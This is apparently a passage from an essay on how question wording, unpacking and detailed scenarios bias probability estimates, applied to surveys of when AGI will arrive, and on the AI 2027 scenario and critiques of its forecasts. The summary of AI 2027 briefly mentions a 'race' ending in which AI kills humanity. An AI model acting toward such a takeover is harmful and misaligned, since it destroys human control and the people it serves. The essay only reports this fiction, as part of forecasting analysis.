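| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of the four outcomes must happen, yet the averages add up to 164%. The sample was small, but even the low end of the margin of error, which runs from 134% to 194%, is well above 100%. Forgetting is a poor explanation, since the outcomes are stretches of time and nobody forgets that a patient might live for another five years. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the result to each group focusing on the period it was asked about and giving too little weight to the others.

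Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the probability that the man would survive his stay in hospital, and half the probability that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If people simply overestimated whatever they had to evaluate, this total would also have exceeded 100%. Support theory predicts a total of 100%, because both groups compare the same two descriptions, and the shares s(A)/[s(A) + s(B)] and s(B)/[s(A) + s(B)] always add up to one. The physicians' total was too high because each of them compared one specific outcome with an unspecified remainder.

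A survey would have the same limitation if it asked half its respondents for the probability of "AGI by 2060" and the other half for the probability of "no AGI by 2060". The two averages would probably add up to about 100%, as they do in the first row of the AGI table. That total couldn't show whether the respondents had neglected causes of delay or routes to early arrival, even though it would look like a sign of sound judgment.

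A more charitable reading is that the physicians took being asked about a particular outcome as a hint that it wasn't improbable. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute, but they had told the physicians that others were evaluating different outcomes. In an earlier study, Tversky and Koehler let chance choose the question by having people take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

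Unpacking can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a CT scan of her head. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did. Both versions stated that many diagnoses were possible.

Koehler and colleagues measure how much the unnamed possibilities lose. If A, B, C and D cover every case, then

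s(not A) = w × [s(B) + s(C) + s(D)]

where w is a number between 0 and 1. If w is 1, the remainder keeps all its support, and if it is 0.5, packing B, C and D together halves it. Suppose four periods in which AGI could arrive each have support 3, and w is 0.5. Someone who judges one period against the rest gives it 3/(3 + 4.5), or 40%. Four people who each judge a different period give a total of 160%, close to the physicians' 164%.

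In one of Koehler and colleagues' experiments, 115 people at Stanford estimated the probability that a student was majoring in each of four social sciences, given one course the student had taken. The instructions spelled out that giving one major 35% meant giving the others 65%. Even so, only seven people had totals of 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course was one that social science students typically take, such as statistics, than when it was French literature or physics. A typical course made all four majors seem more plausible, and people raised all four probabilities, although a rise in one should have meant a fall in another. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. They explain it by letting w fall as the named option gains support:

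w = 1 − β × s(A)

where β is a positive number. With β at 0.05 and four options that each have support 2, w is 0.9 and each option gets 27%, for a total of 108%. If new evidence raises the support for every option to 8, w drops to 0.6 and each gets 36%, for a total of about 143%. The options are still equally strong relative to one another, so none of them should have gained anything.

Impressive news about AI could have this effect on people who judge several routes to AGI separately. A new AI system that writes good code may seem to support every route a little, so a forecaster who considers each in turn could raise the probability of all of them. Brenner and Koehler's model also predicts that people neglect alternatives most when the named option is strong. They illustrate this with an election in which a popular incumbent faces three challengers. People estimating the incumbent's chances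 may ask why the incumbent might lose, without considering how each challenger could win. People estimating the weakest challenger's chances are more likely to think about every rival. Similarly, a researcher with a strong case for present methods may think about why those methods might fall short without considering each of the other routes.

### How many alternatives people can keep in mind

Support theory doesn't explain how memory produces the support for each description. A model called HyGene, short for hypothesis generation, fills in some of the missing steps. Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, describe its three principles, using the example of a clinician whose patient is congested and short of breath. First, the symptoms prompt her to retrieve possible explanations from long-term memory,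 such as bronchitis, asthma and emphysema. Second, she can actively consider only a few of them, because working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has little room. Third, she estimates the probability of bronchitis by comparing its support with the support for the alternatives she still has in mind, so explanations she hasn't retrieved or has no room for don't affect her estimate.

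This may explain the invented AGI forecast, in which each of the four causes of delay had a support of 2 but "no AGI by 2060" had only 4. A forecaster who thought of only two of the causes would give that answer. When the survey writer names all four, the forecaster no longer has to recall them, and when she judges them one at a time, she doesn't have to keep them all in mind at once.

In earlier experiments by Dougherty and colleagues, people tended to think of strong alternatives and overlook weak ones. People with more time or a larger working memory included more alternatives and gave lower probabilities to the option they were judging. Weak alternatives can matter a great deal together. If ten separate causes of delay each have a 2% chance of being the one that keeps AGI from arriving by 2060, their combined probability is 20%, but a forecaster might reasonably consider each too unlikely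 to think about.

An outcome that could happen in many individually unlikely ways should lose the most estimated probability when those ways aren't named. Late arrival of AGI may be such an outcome, since it could result from causes as different as wars, bans and unforeseen technical obstacles. But early arrival could also happen in many ways, through different laboratories, methods or sudden discoveries, and a forecaster may overlook several of them. HyGene doesn't show which list is longer or which one AI researchers can recall more easily.

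Sprenger and colleagues tested HyGene by dividing people's attention. In two experiments, people who were distracted while making their judgments were more subadditive than those who could concentrate, as expected if comparing alternatives takes up limited capacity. In a third experiment, people were distracted while learning the information but made their judgments later with full attention. They gave higher probabilities than people who had learned it without distraction, contrary to HyGene's prediction, but the number of alternatives that people generated fully accounted for the difference. The experiments therefore support the idea that people overrate an option when they think of few alternatives, but count against HyGene's account of how poor learning affects judgment.

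An AI researcher who answers a survey between meetings may resemble the distracted participants. A researcher who has spent years arguing about AGI has had time to think of many alternatives, but still can't consider them all at once. More time to answer might help researchers recall alternatives, and writing them down would also reduce how much they have to hold in working memory.

### Bookmakers and search planners

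Bookmakers' odds are approximate probabilities with money at stake. Odds of 3 to 1 against a team correspond to a probability of 25%, because someone who bets at those odds breaks even if the team wins a quarter of the time. For a football match, the probabilities might be 50% for a home win, 30% for a draw and 25% for an away win. These add up to 105%, and the bookmaker profits from the extra five points. The excess tends to be larger for bets with many possible outcomes, such as which player will score first, than for bets on a win, draw or loss.

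In *How to Be Incoherent and Seductive*, Ayton (1997) examined British bookmakers' odds using support theory. If describing an outcome specifically brings stronger evidence for it to mind, bettors will tend to overrate each outcome a bookmaker names and accept worse odds on it. A bookmaker can then quote odds whose implied probabilities add up to far more than 100%, without believing those probabilities. The odds are only indirect evidence about anyone's judgment, since bookmakers may want a larger margin on bets that are hard to price, and some bettors may enjoy a long shot.

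Sometimes the total probability can't be calculated because some outcomes have no estimate. *How bookies make your money* discusses bets that combine the first goalscorer with the final score, such as Thomas Müller scoring first and Germany winning 3–1. Bookmakers didn't offer odds on every combination, leaving out, for example, Müller scoring first and Germany losing. Similarly, if forecasters estimate the chances of only a few striking AGI scenarios, nobody can tell whether their probabilities are too high in total.

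In search and rescue planning, the residual category is a real place. When someone is lost in the wilderness, planners mark out a search area, divide it into segments and give each a probability. The remaining probability goes to the "rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the area. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, suspected that dividing up only the search area makes planners too confident that the person is inside it. He recruited 32 men at a search and rescue conference, who had planned about 26 searches on average, and showed them a map for a fictional case about a missing deer hunter. Lakes and streams surrounded most of the search area, leaving only a few ways out.

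All the planners first estimated the probabilities that the hunter was inside the area and that he was outside it. Half of them then assigned a probability to each of five ways he could have left, while the other half did the same for five segments of the search area. They all then estimated the overall probabilities again. Those who had considered the ways out raised the probability that he was outside from 19% to 22% on average, and those who had considered the segments lowered it from 16% to 14%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the possibility they had broken down.

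The effect was much larger when the planners estimated the individual ways out. Those estimates added up to an average of 72%, although the same planners had first given the whole outcome 19%. For the segments, the average total was 107%, compared with an initial 82% for the whole area. In all, 25 of the 32 gave the parts a larger total than the whole.

This gap matters for anyone who hopes to correct AGI forecasts by naming causes of delay. Adding up separate estimates for the ways out changed the figure by 53 points, but the planners changed it by only three points when they reconsidered the overall question. AI researchers might likewise give five causes of delay a large combined probability but hardly change their answer when asked again for the chance of late arrival, and the survey team would have to choose which number to report.

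Experience did not make the planners less prone to this effect. Eight of the 16 with the most experience raised their estimate for the possibility they had unpacked, compared with three of the 16 with the least, although that difference could have been due to chance.

Underestimating the probability that a missing person is outside the search area, in the "rest of the world", can be dangerous. Hill wrote in 1997 that searches most often fail to find people in reasonable time because the person has left the area and the planners are slow to extend it. Each failed search should raise the probability that the person is elsewhere, but if planners start with a low estimate, it takes more failed searches to raise it enough. Suppose a full search has a 50% chance of finding someone who is in the area. A team that starts with 20% for the rest of the world will think the person is equally likely to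 be inside or outside the area after two failed searches. A team that starts with 5% will still think the person is probably inside after four failed searches.

Hill also recognised the opposite danger, that planners who have thought too much about the ways out could abandon the right area after the first searchers miss the person, which often happens. He suggested that half the planners could unpack the search area and half the ways out, but wanted research on the accuracy of their judgments first. His own experiment couldn't measure accuracy because the hunter was fictional and had no true location.

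### Which answer is nearer the truth

Most of the other experiments have the same limitation. The 46.8% that the fault-tree students should have put under "all other problems" came from the estimates of people who saw a longer list, not from repair records. The comparison shows that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which list gave the better estimates. In the AGI example, 40% and 57% can't both be the right probability for the same outcome, but both could be wrong.

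A longer list of causes leaves less out, but the resulting estimate isn't always more accurate, because a survey writer can always divide causes further, for example by splitting "a war" into a war over Taiwan, a war in Europe and so on. If eight causes of delay each had support 2, the late outcome would get 16/22, or 73%. Redelmeier and colleagues compare unpacking to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the map becomes more detailed. Anyone who wanted an earlier date could instead add detail to the routes to early arrival. In some experiments, naming more possibilities has lowered the estimate.

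The heart attack case is an exception because the physicians' answers can be compared with outcomes in real patients. All four groups gave their outcome a higher probability than its frequency in the medical literature. Singling out one outcome therefore made the estimates worse, or at least did not correct the overestimate. This should worry anyone who asks experts for the chance of one vivid AGI scenario, whether early or late. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to divide broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. For AGI, that would mean naming routes to early arrival as well as causes of delay, as in the last row of the AGI table, which gives 47%. That figure still depends on the choice of three routes and four causes.

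A higher estimate is easier to justify when the longer list reminds people of something relevant they had forgotten than when it only draws their attention to something they had already taken into account. A survey could distinguish the two by having respondents write down every cause of delay they can think of before they see the list. If naming a ban on AI raises the estimate mainly among people who had not written it down, the list probably filled a gap in their thinking. A similar rise among those who had written it down would suggest they are responding to the wording.

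## When naming more ways lowers the estimate

Naming particular causes can also make an outcome seem less likely. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) describes a 1999 experiment in which students judged the probability of death from "a natural cause" or from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". The two descriptions cover the same deaths, but the students gave the longer one a lower probability. Under support theory, a list should get at least as much support as the general description. The result is an example of superadditivity, in which people judge a whole event more probable than its parts taken together.

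### Typical and atypical examples

Asthma and flu are less typical examples of natural causes of death. To test whether typicality mattered, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski gave 162 British and American students short descriptions, such as one of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated the probability that Sarah hates some types of pets. Others read a version that named a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an atypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Two more groups memorised a list containing one of those examples, then answered the original question without any examples in it.

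| Example | Named in the question | Only memorised beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 57.3% | 55.1% |
| Atypical | 44.6% | 55.0% |

Students who saw no example averaged 56.2%, so naming an atypical example lowered the estimate by almost twelve points. Nothing else made a clear difference. Having horses fresh in memory affected the estimate only when horses were also part of what the students had to judge. This is evidence that availability alone doesn't explain the drop.

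Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, again found that typical examples left estimates unchanged and atypical ones lowered them. When Rottenstreich and Tversky revised support theory in 1997, they predicted in three cases that listing possibilities would raise an estimate, and it did in two. In one of those two, people thought a criminal trial was more likely to end in "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to end without a guilty verdict. The list may have reminded them that juries can fail to agree.

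These findings don't contradict the physicians' 164% or the search planners' large totals, because both groups gave each possibility its own probability. Mentioning a few examples within a single question is a different procedure, and its effect is much harder to predict.

### How a weak example displaces better ones

Sloman and colleagues suggest that people interpret categories narrowly. Someone judging the chance of death from disease thinks of a few typical diseases, perhaps cancer and heart disease, and judges the whole category by them. If the question mentions cirrhosis, they may think about cirrhosis instead of cancer.

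Suppose the forecaster who gave "no AGI by 2060" a probability of 40% had thought of two causes of delay, each with support 2, against support of 6 for arrival. A survey writer then asks her about "no AGI by 2060, because of a solar storm that wrecks the power grid or for any other reason", and she gives the solar storm support of 0.2. If she added the storm to her two causes, her probability would rise to 4.2/10.2, or 41%. If the storm replaces one of them, her probability falls to 2.2/8.2, or 27%.

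Naming a worldwide ban on AI could have the same effect on a forecaster who thinks governments will never agree to one. If she gave it support of 0.5, her answer would fall to 29%. But an unusual example can also raise her answer if she finds it convincing. If the survey writer mentions a shortage of electricity, which she had overlooked and now gives support of 5, the same replacement raises her answer to 7/13, or 54%. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, reports that Sloman and colleagues also found such increases.

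Estimates of how long something will take show a similar pattern, which is relevant to surveys that ask what year AGI will arrive. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas asked 152 Italian students how many minutes they would need to format a dictionary entry. The average estimate was 8.5 minutes when the question gave no examples, 6.2 when it mentioned italics and boldface, and 12.7 when it mentioned special phonetic characters. All the students could see the finished page, so the examples gave them no new information. The drop from the general question was statistically significant, but the rise was not after correcting for multiple comparisons.

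In another of their experiments, 101 students estimated how long they would take to get ready for a date after jogging. They gave longer estimates when the question mentioned taking off their running clothes than when it mentioned putting on the clothes they had chosen (74 and 49 minutes, adjusted for the mix of men and women). Hadjichristidis and his co-authors think that people picture what comes after the named step more fully than what comes before it. If so, AGI might seem closer to respondents who have just read about the last obstacle than to those who have just read about the next one.

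In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2016) explain the drop differently. In their model, people estimate a probability by moving from one possibility to another and counting how many belong to the category they are judging. They tend to stay longer on likely possibilities than on unlikely ones. A forecaster who starts from the solar storm would therefore soon abandon it, and might next think of a way for AGI to arrive on time.

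To test the model, Dasgupta and her co-authors told 59 people about one object in a scene, such as a table, and gave them 20 seconds to estimate the chance that the scene also contained something beginning with a certain letter. Naming typical examples ("chair, computer, curtain" for C) raised the estimates, and naming atypical ones ("cannon, cow, canoe") lowered them. The time limit may explain why typical examples raised estimates here but not in Sloman's experiments, since people in a hurry are less likely to think of typical examples themselves. In a later version, people also had to remember some digits, and atypical examples lowered their estimates more.

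A further experiment, with 180 people, showed that an example's effect depends on its setting. Naming a coffee maker lowered estimates for things found near a road, where it would be odd, but not for things found near a sink, where it is typical. Similarly, a ban may seem a typical cause of delay to someone who works on AI policy but an atypical one to an engineer, so mentioning it could lower the engineer's estimate without lowering the policy worker's.

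The drop can also carry over to the next question. In *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017) asked 84 people about objects whose names begin with C, and then about objects whose names begin with C or R. Atypical examples in the first question lowered the estimates for both questions, even though the second contained no examples. An AI researcher who has just judged the chance of delay by "a solar storm or some other disaster" might then underestimate the chance of any kind of delay.

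### Weak reasons and what people infer from them

Psychologists have found a similar drop when they give people a weak reason to expect something. In one experiment by Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (Brown University, 2011), participants estimated the chance that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who also read that the Senate had passed a bill offering buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than those who had not, even though other people rated the credit as evidence in favour. In two of the five experiments, participants chose between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $30 if a predicted outcome happened, which was worth taking at any probability above one third. Those given weak supporting evidence took the gamble less often.

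Sloman again explains this by saying that people focus on the cause in front of them and neglect the rest. But they may also be reasonably inferring that no stronger evidence exists, as a juror might when a prosecutor's whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested this with a game about five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A contestant who wanted the judge to believe that the sticks' average length was above five inches could show one stick. Taken at face value, a six-inch stick slightly supports that claim, but it is evidence against it if it is the longest the contestant has.

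Of the 723 participants, 67% expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When those participants saw weak evidence, their average belief in the contestant's claim fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other participants stayed at 50.1. The inference therefore explains the drop in this game, but Barnett and colleagues accept that neglect of alternatives could also play a part. Respondents who suspect a survey team of favouring late dates might take a solar storm as the best reason the team could find. They would have less reason to if they thought the team was neutral.

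### Lists that are long, repetitive or full of small numbers

Accurate, familiar detail can lower an estimate. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found that it often did across six studies, especially when people already had the details in mind. When people answered in words instead of numbers, they judged rolling "a 2, 4 or 6" on a die less likely than rolling an even number. Redden and Frederick suggest that a longer description is harder to process and that people take the difficulty as a sign of improbability. This resembles the claim about felt ease that did poorly in large replications, although those mostly tested the difficulty of recalling examples, not of reading them.

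The number of causes people think of for themselves may matter in the same way. *Making probability judgments of future product failures* (Keller et al., 2012) found that consumers who imagined reasons why a product might fail thought failure more likely than those who imagined none, but that the effect rose and then fell as they imagined more reasons.

Listing a small probability for each cause can also lower people's estimate of the total. Karmarkar and Kupor (2023) told people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some also read how the 58% was divided among seven kinds of flea, such as 8% from one and 10% from another, and they judged infection less likely. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the data and found that a minority with extremely low answers had produced much of the difference. They then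 repeated the experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. Those who mentioned the 58% showed no effect, while some of the others had averaged the small numbers instead of adding them. A survey that gives a war 5%, a ban 4% and a slump 8% could mislead some respondents in the same way unless it also states the total.

The variety of the examples also affects estimates. In four experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai found that, overall, people gave higher probabilities when a list's examples were diverse than when they were similar. For instance, they asked how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". The diverse version replaced Budapest and Prague with Marseilles and Helsinki, and perhaps raised estimates because each city brought a different part of Europe to mind.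 By the same logic, listing a war, a slump and a technical obstacle should raise the estimated chance of delay more than listing three kinds of government ban.

### Questions about which people know little

Superadditivity can also appear without any examples. When separate groups of medical students judged the chances of survival and death, their average estimates added up to almost exactly 100%, as support theory predicts. But *A note on superadditive probability judgment* (Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, 1999) showed that the total can fall below 100%. This happens when people know little about either option, because each group finds little evidence for the option it judges and pays too little attention to the lack of evidence for the other.

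Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001), in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100%. They revised support theory's basic equation so that people can treat the option they are judging differently from its alternative, and the new equation predicted probabilities better than the old one. A made-up formula, not theirs, can illustrate how one rule might produce both errors:

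P(A) = s(A) / [s(A) + 0.8 × s(B) + 1]

The 0.8 represents reduced attention to the alternative, and the 1 represents a general reluctance to commit without evidence. If both options have support of 10, each gets 53% and the total is 105%. If both have support of 2, each gets 43% and the total is 87%.

This matters for AGI forecasts because respondents to ESPAI's fixed-years questions give only the probability of arrival. Suppose a respondent who knows little about the 2050s would give a probability of 43% to AGI by 2055 and also 43% to no AGI by then. Her recorded answer would be 43% for arrival, leaving 57% for later or never, although she considers the two outcomes equally likely. Her lack of knowledge would then make the forecast too late, consistent with the rival argument. If she were asked for the probability of no AGI by 2055 instead, the same lack of knowledge would make the forecast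 too early.

### Events far in the future

Construal level theory holds that people picture distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail. In *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates*, Wakslak and Trope found that people led to think abstractly gave lower probabilities than people led to think concretely, even when the task that led them to think that way was unrelated to the events they judged.

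If a date such as 2090 makes people think abstractly, they may give a lower probability to whatever outcome they are asked about. People asked about AGI arriving between 2075 and 2100 would then give too little probability to late dates, while people asked about AGI arriving by 2100 would give too much to "later or never". Bilgin and Brenner (2008) found that the wording of a description affects probability estimates more when the event is further away. The examples in a question should therefore affect estimates more for late AGI dates than for the next few years, though a gap of decades may not have the same effect as the distances psychologists usually study.

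### Predictions for AGI surveys

These experiments and the earlier results on unpacking suggest how changing a question about "no AGI by 2060" would affect the answers. The following predictions need testing on AGI questions.

| Change to the survey | Predicted probability of no AGI by 2060 |
|---|---|
| Respondents judge each cause of delay separately and the team adds the answers | Higher |
| The question names a convincing cause that respondents had overlooked | Higher |
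| The question names causes of different kinds instead of similar ones | Higher |
| The question names a cause that most respondents already have in mind | Unchanged, or slightly higher if they are in a hurry |
| The question names a cause that respondents find far-fetched | Lower |
| The question gives a small probability for each cause but no total | Lower, mainly because of a minority |
| Respondents have just answered a question about a far-fetched cause | Lower |

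The same changes should shift the forecast in the opposite direction when they concern early arrival. Naming a far-fetched route to AGI by 2030, such as a breakthrough by a lone programmer, could lower the estimated probability of early arrival and so push the forecast later.

A survey could test the effect of a far-fetched cause fairly cheaply. One group of AI researchers could rate how typical and how likely possible causes of delay seem. Others could then answer versions of the question that name a strong cause, a weak one or none. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, about 140 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. The survey team could also tell half of those who see the solar storm that a computer picked it at random from a long list. If that half's estimates of delay fell as much as the other half's, the drop could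 hardly be explained by people inferring that the survey writer had no better reason to offer.

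## Detailed stories and multiplied steps in AGI forecasts

Some forecasters write a story in which one event leads to another until AGI arrives. Others list every step that has to happen first and multiply the probabilities. A story can make an arrival date seem more likely than it is, and a list of steps can make it seem less likely.

### Stories that seem likelier than their endings

Whenever two events both happen, each of them happens, so the pair can't be more probable than either one alone:

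P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

By the conjunction rule, each event that a writer adds to a story can only lower the story's probability, because all the events must happen and each one rules out some futures. Unpacking an event into a list of the ways it could happen leaves its true probability unchanged, because any one of them is enough and the list covers the same futures.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. They told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second option can't be more probable, because it excludes younger men who had heart attacks, but 58% of the students chose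 it. In another group, who were asked about a heart attack in one man and the age of a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the error. Being over 55 apparently made the heart attack seem more likely because age helps to explain it.

Professional forecasters broke the rule too. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The forecasters also estimated the probability of a fall in oil consumption, and 245 students judged similar pairs, including one about a flood. The table gives the geometric means of the estimates.

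| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Event added to the description | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete break in US–Soviet relations | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes the flood | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 2% chance and thinks a break in relations would follow an invasion 20% of the time. The probability of both is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%. If she starts from the 20% and doesn't reduce it enough to account for how unlikely an invasion is, her estimate will be too high.

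But the forecasters may have reasoned better than this suggests. Each saw only one version of the question, so none judged two events more probable than one of them alone. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked. If so, 0.47% could be a reasonable estimate for both events together, and the mistake would be the 0.14% for the break alone, which should have been at least as high. This explanation doesn't apply to the students who judged the heart attack, because they saw both statements side by side.

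Tversky and Kahneman found that a suggested cause or motive tends to raise a probability estimate when it is plausible, fairly likely in itself and not obvious. In one of their problems, students thought it more likely that a businessman under investigation had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee at all. The oil question probably showed a smaller effect because a fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices.

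Like a longer list of causes, a story about AGI can therefore improve a reader's estimate if they had overlooked something, such as AI speeding up AI research, but make it worse if they had already allowed for it.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but could be very misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities. Scenarios make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A laboratory's plan to build AGI by 2030 could therefore lead forecasters to lower their estimates for later dates, and a plan for a worldwide ban until 2075 could lead them to lower their estimates for earlier ones.

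The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Burdensome Details*, applied the finding to futurists who tell elaborate stories. He advises readers to lower their probability estimate for every "and" and to ask how the writer could know each detail. He measures improbability in bits, each of which halves the probability. In his example, President Reagan cutting support to local governments has an improbability of one bit, and Reagan supporting unwed mothers has four. Together they have five, a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. In an experiment he cites, 68% of people thought the pair more likely than support for unwed mothers alone. He thinks they averaged the two, so that the believable policy made the surprising one easier to accept. Adding the bits is correct only if each event's improbability already takes the earlier events into account.

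### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most widely read stories of this kind. A fictional company, OpenBrain, begins in mid-2025 with impressive but unreliable AI agents. AI takes over all of the company's programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI kills humanity, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people informed the text.

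In 2021 the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an earlier scenario that correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says that someone who didn't notice the scenario's date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. This shows that a detailed story can be informative even when much of its detail is wrong, though people remember successful scenarios more readily than failed ones.

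Kokotajlo and colleagues called their 2025 scenario their best guess and also "one of many possible futures". Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they had wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed scenario could be. He accepted that vague statements are more likely to be true, but thought specific hypotheses were worth working through even if any particular one is unlikely.

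The scenario's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but not when they published. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". An invented forecast shows how these can differ:

| Arrival | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
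| 2028 | 15% | 38% |
| 2029 | 12% | 50% |
| Later or never | 50% | 100% |

No single year is more likely than 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and there is a 77% chance that AGI arrives after 2027 or never. A reader who mistakes the story's date for the forecaster's median would be almost three years too early.

Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier. By mid-2025 his median was 2028, partly because of the team's modelling. He later gave late 2029 as his median for the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that median to mid-2028. By August he also gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human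 researchers without AI. In November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress.

A detailed story has the advantage that anyone can check it as events unfold. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, events that the scenario placed at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would take about 32 months (21/0.65) and happen in late 2027. Events placed at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. In July they raised the figure to about 75%. By November, an estimate from the research organisation METR implied that AI was speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times, which Lifland and colleagues put five months ahead of the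 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of that much acceleration by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

These changes suggest that writing a vivid story didn't lock its authors into their original beliefs, since they adopted later dates while the story was still attracting readers and changed them again when new measurements came in. They may still have given more weight to early dates than they would have without writing it. The story could have affected readers quite differently, since they were not updating a model every few months.

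### Criticism of the scenario's evidence

The website had almost a million visitors in its first few weeks. A computational physicist who reviewed the code behind the dates argued that people trusted the scenario more than its evidence warranted because it combined a compelling story with seemingly rigorous research. In the physicist's view, readers saw a vivid narrative beside impressive graphs and assumed that the dates came from data, when the forecasters had chosen many of the important numbers by judgment.

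The physicist's main example was a curve for the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In one version of the model, this length starts at fifteen minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for all future doublings is therefore

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve reaches tasks of infinite length in under four years from any starting task length, even fifteen nanoseconds. It might still be a fair approximation over a short period, but the physicist found little evidence for choosing it over others. Across six alternative curves that arguably fitted the available data, the forecast for when AI would outperform human programmers ranged from less than a year away to never.

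Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted several corrections, dropped one of the arguments for the curve and paid the critic $500. He agreed that having so many numbers to choose was a reason to distrust the forecast. However, he argued that any AGI forecast requires such choices, because nobody has measured some important influences on the date, and that their model was the least bad one available. His updated model had medians of 2029 and 2030 for AI that outperforms human programmers, but still gave a 25–40% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027.

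A chance of that size justifies setting a story in 2027, but it doesn't justify expecting those events that year. So far, progress has stayed fairly close to the scenario, which supports its authors' judgment. It is weaker evidence for the disputed curve, because the authors also relied on expert feedback, exercises and their own experience.

### Whether reading a scenario changes forecasts

No published experiment seems to have measured how reading *AI 2027*, or any similar story, affects when people expect AGI. The closest study is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. Each expert read one of four short texts, chosen at random. One was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field describes as a vivid and emotionally resonant scenario of the near future. Two were warnings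 about technology, one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and one by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". They became slightly more concerned about AI risk, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The vivid scenario had much the same effect as the magazine article. When Field asked what they found implausible in the texts, one answered, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

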